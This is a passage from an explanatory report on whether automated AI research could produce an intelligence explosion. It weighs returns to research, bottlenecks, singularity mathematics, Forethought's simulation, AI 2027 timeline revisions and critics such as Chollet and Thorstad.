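Another reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. A company or AI system limited to fixed hardware would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms there are to find.

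Allowing for dependence on scale would lower estimates of *r*. But Ho also thinks software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, not threefold, which would raise the estimates. He finds the net effect unclear, though he now considers a software explosion less likely than he used to. He still sees a roughly 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

### Data and feedback that software cannot check

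Better data probably also accounts for much of what is counted as algorithmic progress. Ho compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If training efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would have risen about a millionfold over that period, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. During those years, developers also moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at particular tasks.

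Some of these gains can't be repeated indefinitely. In distillation, for example, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, a small language model made this way, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But the larger model has to be trained first, and distillation mostly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the pretraining data also brings a one-off gain.

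Data for later training is more promising, because AI can help produce it. Ho even suggests that a software explosion might come from building better reinforcement learning environments. These are easiest to build for tasks where a program can check the answers. For other tasks, developers need human judgments or a model that grades answers well.

AI research includes a lot of work of this kind. Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the open model Tülu 3, makes this a central objection to an intelligence explosion in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). AlphaGo became superhuman in a closed game whose rules determine the winner. Lambert argues that improving a language model is much messier, and that researchers get many of their ideas by looking through data and following hunches. His team found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved Tülu 3's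 mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find, which an AI system optimizing a single score might never have made.

A reader who expects a rapid intelligence explosion replied to Lambert that an AI system able to automate all of AI research could, by definition, do the messy parts too. That is correct, so Lambert's argument is mainly about how hard full automation will be to reach. The argument still matters because training on easily checked tasks may not produce good judgment about data. In Epoch AI's 2026 trials on its own work, models preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that their judgment still falls short.

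Algorithms may also make better use of the available data. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has worked this way, so a fixed supply of data need not become a bottleneck. A shortage of data would therefore probably slow an acceleration, but the lack of a reliable way to judge research could stop it, because more researchers would produce more results that nobody could trust.

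### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work 100 times faster but does not affect the other ten. The project now takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only ten times as fast. If AI instead made 99 of the 100 days of work 100 times faster, the project would be about 50 times as fast.

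Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the software that AI improves. If the cost of training a model is divided equally between two processes and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Some parts also have natural limits. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, improving the program can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easiest to automate and progress then slows because the rest has not kept up. The largest gains may come from making models cheaper to run, where improvements are quick to check, and the smallest from new model designs, which are expensive to test.

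The 100-day example assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they would change it. If running experiments took researchers almost no time but choosing them stayed slow, a team might test fifty ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best one. That would ease the bottleneck as long as the team had enough compute for all fifty tests.

AI may also learn to do the remaining tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI automates tasks fast enough. If the share of work left for people falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times and then to 1,000 times. Slow progress on a task would therefore delay an acceleration, though an essential task that AI never mastered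 would stop it.

### Work that must happen in sequence

A company that doubles its factories and workers can at least double its output, because the new factories can copy the old ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that research is different because two teams that invent the same algorithm achieve little more than one would. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine their results.

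The standard growth equation uses the exponent λ to allow for some duplication but sets no maximum pace. Trammell adds a limit on the number of researchers who can work together productively. Raising that limit requires what he calls parallelisation technology, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. If a company has ten million AI researchers but current methods can use only 100,000, the rest don't speed up research.

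AI researchers can work on raising this limit too, so the outcome depends on how fast it rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it makes no difference to the growth equation's prediction.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may bring a higher growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

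One reason for the limit is that many computations depend on earlier ones. During training, for example, each adjustment to a network starts from the result of the previous one. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or some other technical advance.

The other reason is coordination. Copies of an AI model can share code and results immediately, without years of education, so replacing people with AI could raise the limit a great deal at once. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, perhaps even more varied than human teams.

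Researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time. Results levelled off in METR's test on that problem, but the agents may have either duplicated work or used up the easy improvements. Trammell's test would have to separate these explanations, because only duplication would be evidence for the limit.

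Training a new frontier model can take months. If each run took three months, a company could complete at most four in a row each year, however many researchers it had. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2025 forecast that frontier training runs would stop getting longer by around 2027, but if runs still took several months, the wait for each new model would still be long.

Forethought replies that better algorithms could make both training runs and experiments progressively shorter. If training became ten times as efficient, a three-month run would take nine days. The run would still take three months, though, if the company used the gain to train a better model. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. According to figures Ho collected, individual improvements made after training have usually helped as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 30. The length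 of training runs would therefore slow the loop but probably not stop it.

### AI-designed chips and revenue that buys compute

More chips would relieve the shortage of research compute and allow larger training runs. AI could help by designing better chips and automating the factories that make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates how likely each feedback loop is to sustain accelerating progress by itself, giving about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

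These numbers are judgments, but their order makes sense. Expanding chip production depends less on new ideas, because a second factory can copy the first. It is also the slowest of the three, because factories take years to build.

Companies can also use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. Davidson and colleagues combine this economic loop with feedback between different areas of research, such as software and hardware. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other areas. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. That date depends on the trends continuing, so the more useful finding is that a small amount of automation outside software can matter a great deal.

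Cunningham and colleagues express the combined condition as a sum:

research loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1.

Their figures for the research loop multiply to a little under 0.6, so the two economic loops would have to supply slightly more than 0.4. Suppose 10% more training compute and data produced a model that earned 3% more revenue, and the company spent the money on 3% more of both. That loop would contribute 0.3, and the other would have to supply a little over 0.1. The real values are unknown. AI companies get most of their money from investors, so their budgets can grow faster than revenue while investors are optimistic and shrink when they are not.

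The supply of money and electricity will eventually limit these loops too. If spending on AI started at 0.5% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed total world output in less than five years. Cunningham and colleagues also report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

If the supply of chips stopped growing, a dependence on ever larger training runs would stop an acceleration, and so would a shortage of research compute if experiments and labour are complements. If the supply keeps growing, these limits would only slow an acceleration, by tying AI progress to the time it takes to design chips and build factories. An essential task that only people can do, or judgments that only people can make, could stop an acceleration even with more chips. Work that must happen in sequence would more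 likely slow an acceleration than stop it, unless methods of coordinating researchers improve too slowly to support more than steady growth.

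## How fast the growth could be, and where it would stop

If AI progress starts to accelerate by itself, the consequences depend on what kind of growth follows. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year. If the factor keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential. If it rises steeply enough, the quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. The table gives an example of each, starting from 1.

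| Year | Exponential (doubles every year) | Faster than exponential (×2, then ×4, then ×8) | Singularity at year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | – |

The last column is the smallest for almost the whole four years. If the middle column grows smoothly between the values shown, the last one overtakes it only about a day and a half before the end of year 4. Growth can therefore start slowly and still reach a singularity, or be very fast without ever reaching one.

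### Solomonoff's model

The last column follows a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, which Ord uses as an illustration. Computing speeds had been doubling at a steady rate, a pattern called Moore's law. Solomonoff supposed that AI systems took over the work of keeping it going. Each doubling in speed then halves the time the next one takes, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 illustration.

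| Doubling | Time it takes | Finished after | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1.4 days before the end of year 4 | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes before the end of year 4 | about 1 million |

The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more researchers and money. Nobody could manufacture a new generation of chips in two minutes, however fast the designers thought. Ord still finds the model instructive. A model can break down near the date when it reaches infinity and still describe the earlier years well.

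### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

The equation that economists use for returns to research can also give infinite growth in a finite time. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation.

Suppose the speed of progress depends on the current level of capability, *A*, so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). The time needed to climb from a starting level *A*₀ to infinity is then

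∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity.

Economists usually make *f* a power of *A*. If the power is above 1, the integral is finite, so all faster-than-exponential growth in these models ends in a singularity. But if *f*(*A*) is *A* × log *A*, growth is faster than exponential and the integral is infinite, so there is no date at which capability becomes infinite. Ord concedes that few functions fall in this gap. The gap becomes much more important once he allows for the fact that AI improves in rounds:

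1. AI systems help to build a better system, which then helps to build the next. Each round takes some time, the generation time, and adds a finite gain.
2. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, such as a day, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Finitely many finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each one is.
3. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds before a fixed date. The generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly: they pass ten years after about 12,000 rounds and keep adding up without limit.
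4. The gains also have to add up without limit, but they needn't grow. Adding 1 in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then ½, then ⅓.

A short doubling time does not imply a short generation time, which is how long each round of self-improvement takes. If every round takes a month, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and so on, the doubling time falls towards zero, but there are still only twelve rounds in a year.

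Growth that never reaches a singularity can be far faster in practice, and far more alarming, than growth that does. Ord gives an example without a singularity in which the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies capability, *A*, by 2 to the power of *A*. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first three rounds. After the fourth, about two years in, it is a number with 620 digits. In his other example, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/*n* to capability. This growth reaches a singularity after about a century, but after 50 years capability has risen by only about 69.

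Ord's result is therefore a good reason to reject forecasts of literally infinite growth, but it offers little reassurance about an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. He makes a similar point when he notes that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

The result also limits what measurements can show. If capability grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on the whole future course of the feedback, including at levels of capability that nobody has observed. Ord therefore considers measured returns above the threshold for acceleration to be limited evidence that acceleration will continue, especially when the estimate is rough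 and close to the threshold. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting the program that runs it, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the technique that prints the most advanced chips would take decades.

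If there is a minimum generation time, Ord expects an explosion to have phases. Suppose, for illustration, that each round doubles capability, and that AI can shorten a round from a year to a month but no further:

1. People do the research, and capability doubles every year.
2. AI does more and more of the work, and the rounds get shorter. Growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but now it is 4,096-fold a year.
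4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth fades.

The third phase depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain. Ord finds this plausible, but if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI research effort, the gains will shrink and growth will slow before capability nears any ceiling. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, capability would rise in a straight line.

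### Possible ceilings

Discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume that it would continue until AI was as intelligent as anything could be. Ord lists several lower levels at which it might stop, as well as that one:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system.
- Resources are limited. The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
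- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best use of the same computing power.
- Training data may lack information that people rarely put into words, so a very intelligent system could still be poor at some skills.
- The AI system that starts the process may have weaknesses that stop it before any of these limits apply.

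Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels. If one company's systems got stuck with one type of network, they might stop improving far below the level reached by a company that found a better type.

A ceiling can also be hard to detect in advance. In the simplest model of growth with a ceiling *K*, the growth rate is *k*(1 − *A*/*K*), where *A* is the current level and *k* is the rate when the ceiling is far away. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without one. At half the ceiling, which is less than seven doublings later, growth is half as fast. An AI system whose abilities were doubling every month could therefore go from almost no sign of a limit to a clear slowdown in about seven months.

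### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Some measures of capability could become infinite without anything impossible happening. Suppose a system improves from one mistake in every 10 tasks to one in 100, then one in 1,000. If it then stops making mistakes altogether, the average number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, but the success rate rises only from 99.9% to 100%.

Ord warns that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean that a model never failed at the kinds of tasks in METR's test, however long they were. Such a model could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job, and another model might do much harder tasks with far less computing power.

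The choice of scale can also make the same progress look exponential or linear. Chess players have Elo ratings, and on the usual scale a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. If a program's rating rises by 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A claim that AI progress is faster than exponential therefore means little without a stated measure. The choice of scale matters less to whether there is a singularity, because if either the rating or the odds became infinite, the other would too.

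### Forethought's simulation

For an explosion that stays finite, a more useful question is how many years of ordinary progress it would fit into one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates this with a simulation that begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or to let people catch up. The simulation has three main parameters:

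- *The initial speed-up.* Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- *The returns to research, r.* After an adjustment for limited research compute, *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Forethought thinks it about 60% likely that *r* is above 1 and progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump.
- *The distance to the ceiling.* Software can become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches its limits. As it gets closer, *r* gradually falls to zero.

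Forethought drew these values at random many times and ran the simulation for each set. The results, rounded to one significant figure, were:

| Ordinary progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to OpenAI's o3.

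The 60% figure depends much more on the initial speed-up than on the feedback that follows. Forethought assumes software has supplied half of recent progress, so making three years of ordinary progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. About 60% of the values Forethought draws for the initial speed-up are above six. The chance would therefore be about the same if the pace stayed constant after the first day, which means the runs where progress speeds up roughly cancel out those where it slows down.

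Feedback matters more for the larger outcome, ten years of ordinary progress in one. That requires software to improve 20 times as fast on average, with the ceiling at least ten orders of magnitude away. If the pace stayed constant after the initial jump, only about 10% of runs would meet both conditions, half the 20% that Forethought reports. Thirty years of progress in one would take 30 orders of magnitude, well beyond the range Forethought considers, unless AI found an entirely new way to make progress.

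The initial speed-up is hard to estimate. In one survey that Forethought used, five researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. The simulation also assumes that extra labour can partly replace extra experiments. If research effort could rise only fivefold, as the figures from American manufacturing imply, three years of progress in one year would be impossible. The limit is even less certain. Forethought estimates that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before AI learned as efficiently as people do, and largely guesses at how much further it could go. It calls the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

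### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027 that is faster than most of those in Forethought's simulations. Forethought made a rough calculation that there is about a 20% chance of an even faster one.

These forecasters later moved their dates back, then forward again. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on a team of the best people in the world with no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat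 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to imply that AI had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. That would be five months ahead of the scenario. They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research taste | July or September 2027 |
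| Extend Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these methods rely on recent data from one company, and several use the same staff polls. The runs that remain in the last method also come from a small and unusual part of the model's forecast, because even with Kokotajlo's settings, the full model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Such an unlikely result may mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered possible flaws but reached no firm conclusion.

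Changing one assumption can also move the dates a long way. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two kinds of research taste. The first is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold in a large one, which AI can practise because somebody eventually runs the large one. The second is judging whether a better score reflects something of real value, which is much harder to check. Nobody has measured well how fast either kind improves. If both improve as fast as research taste does in the AI Futures model, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything arrives in June 2027. If the second kind improves at a sixth of that speed, it arrives in February 2029.

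### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, better models should speed up its researchers even more, and those researchers should produce better models sooner. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year of November 2026.

How much progress AI makes depends on how fast the pace compounds. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be. If it stays at that pace, the next year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace instead doubles after each quarter, the four quarters will bring half a year's worth, then one, two and four years' worth, or 7.5 in all. We can't tell which of these will happen from one measured doubling of the pace. Ord's warning about measurements over a limited period applies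 here.

Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and says it depends on compounding. Her estimate that AI has sped up researchers about tenfold is also very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes that last estimate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in research compute. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in research compute is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. Using a model by Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, he calculates that doubling the growth of research compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

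He also tests the size of the claimed speed-up by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep frontier AI. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

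That comparison weakens Cotra's tenfold figure less than it seems to. OpenAI's researchers were choosing between its latest AI and the older GPT-5.2, not between AI and no AI, so their answers leave out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. They also work at a different company. But the gap between 1.3 and 7 is too large for Cotra's figure to be a reliable starting point. Tadepalli's argument about research compute is harder to answer without data that Anthropic hasn't released.

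Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's simulation, takes a position between these two. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he treats the evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. The acceleration at Anthropic counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra compute, but it doesn't test the view that a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times today's pace, because progress hasn't got that fast. Davidson thinks it "could still go either way", which seems the best reading of the evidence so far.

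### How AI forecasts have done

Forecasts of rapid AI progress have recently been more accurate than forecasts of slow progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

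Some of the misses were large:

- In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026.
- Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It got there in April.
- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

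Todd also reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. But AI company earnings have exceeded its forecast. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's revenue forecast for 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

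Many of the misses also share a cause. Todd says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the new trend continued, those forecasts were all too slow. Ten such misses are more like one mistake than ten independent signs that forecasters underestimate AI.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research have also been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra recalls forecasting in January that METR's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.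 In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to be as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

This record is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme, but it is much weaker support for a date in 2027. The forecasts Todd scored are mostly about tests and revenue over a year or two, when people still did most of the research. *AI 2027* has been nearly right about the period before an intelligence explosion, but it is too early to check its most important prediction, that automated research leads to superintelligence within months.

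Forecasters also tend to be overconfident, whichever outcome they expect. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. On one question, about programming contests, people could have answered 0 to 100%, but their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them.

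## Whether faster AI research would produce superintelligence

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. Training methods could improve very quickly and still produce models that are brilliant at some things and mediocre at others. Most forecasts of superintelligence assume that once AI can do AI research, it will soon be able to do everything else, which Reed describes as almost the default story of AI progress.

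### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones contribute to the loop in which AI improves AI, so that loop can accelerate while broad capabilities lag behind.

How far they lag depends on how much each algorithmic improvement adds to them. In this made-up example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes three-quarters as long as the last but adds half as many points to a model's score on broad tasks.

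| Doubling in efficiency | Months it takes | Points gained on broad tasks | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Second | 9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Third | 6.75 | 1 | 0.15 |

The algorithms improve faster and faster, while the broad score rises more and more slowly. If the points per doubling had shrunk by only a quarter each time, the score would have risen at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broad capabilities to accelerate can be written as

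*a* + *b* > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage rise in d*A*/d*t*, the speed at which algorithms improve, when the algorithms get 1% better. If *a* is above 1, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself. The other term, *b*, is the percentage change, for the same 1% improvement, in how strongly broad capabilities respond to better algorithms. In the example, *a* is about 1.4 and *b* is −1, so the sum is about 0.4, well below 1.

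One reason *b* might be negative is that training data is scarce for everything except optimising algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, but they admit that separating tasks this cleanly is a simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include other easily checked work, such as much of mathematics and coding. It could also lead to progress on other tasks. For example, a system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help with almost any job.

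The loop can also weaken within AI research, because the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would fade. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive training processes, repeatedly doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total cost by 25%, then 17%, 10% and 6%. Anyone who measured the feedback during the first doubling would find a strong loop and could mistake a spurt for the start of self-sustaining acceleration. The evidence from Anthropic doesn't rule out that its doubled pace is such a spurt.

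### Mathematics and open-ended research in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues suggested that a narrow acceleration might bring solutions to long-standing mathematical puzzles but slow progress in messier fields. Events that autumn largely fit this description. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report from June that has since been updated, lists some of the results. AI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It also produced a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, into another programming language in under two weeks.

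AI did much worse at research without checkable answers. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on the questions behind unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents designed, ran and interpreted experiments, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents managed the engineering but failed at most of the rest. They made poor use of feedback and did not start again when an approach had obviously failed.

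AI is also getting better at open-ended work. In Epoch AI's tests based on its own work, the best average score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, though research tasks remained a weakness. Progress in 2026 was therefore uneven, but broad capabilities don't appear to have stopped improving.

The conference study also complicates the distinction between narrow and broad, because the agents failed at AI research itself. If AI research needs a lot of judgment, it will be harder to automate fully, but AI that can fully automate it will already have some of the judgment that other fields need. A purely narrow acceleration is more likely before full automation, while people still supply the judgment.

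*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against ranking all minds on a single scale. A system can excel at one type of task without having broad ability, or fail at a seemingly obvious task despite having it. On this view, neither the proofs nor the failed research projects can settle how general today's models are.

### Chollet on environment and friction

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In his summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also wrote that human intelligence is mostly in civilisation rather than in brains, and is currently limited by the environment. In a passage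 quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he adds that billions of human brains have come and gone, and none has on its own designed an intelligence greater than itself.

That is true, but no brain has designed an airliner on its own either. AI companies are large organisations, and they train their models on much of what people have written down. If human intelligence is mostly outside the brain, a model trained on that writing already has a good part of it.

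As for general intelligence, a reader in the online discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replied that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people in this universe, not in every conceivable one. There is also a formal definition of general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues use a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent as

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ),

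summed over every task μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect on the task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can compute this score exactly, but it shows that general intelligence can be a coherent matter of degree.

Later evidence has weakened the claim that the environment is what limits intelligence, at least for AI. AI agents' time horizons have grown from seconds to at least 16 hours on tasks where they generally get the same instructions and tools as people. Better programs around the models helped, but much of the growth must have come from better models.

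Chollet's other main argument, that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and that larger groups are harder to coordinate, has held up better. More recently, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that models will become central to AI development, but that loss and repetition will increase as a company uses more computing power and agents on a problem, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. This argument fits METR's finding that agents' results levelled off as spending rose. It fits less well with the doubled pace at Anthropic, though that has lasted only about a year.

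### Thorstad on sustained growth

Thorstad grants that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. His example is world population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. In a famous 1960 model, it reached infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

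Thorstad has five reasons for doubt:

- Such unusual growth needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
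- Intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

The last reason is the weakest, because when a chess or Go rating rises steadily, the odds of winning rise exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, though people can reasonably deny that it measures intelligence.

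His criticism of Chalmers has held up better. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the early days of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out, so it can't show that the thesis holds through many rounds of self-improvement. METR's study of Anthropic is far better evidence, but it also covers only a short period. Researchers now have estimates of the returns to research, some of them above the threshold for acceleration, so it is no longer fair to call the growth assumptions unsupported. But nobody has evidence that such growth would continue through many orders of magnitude.

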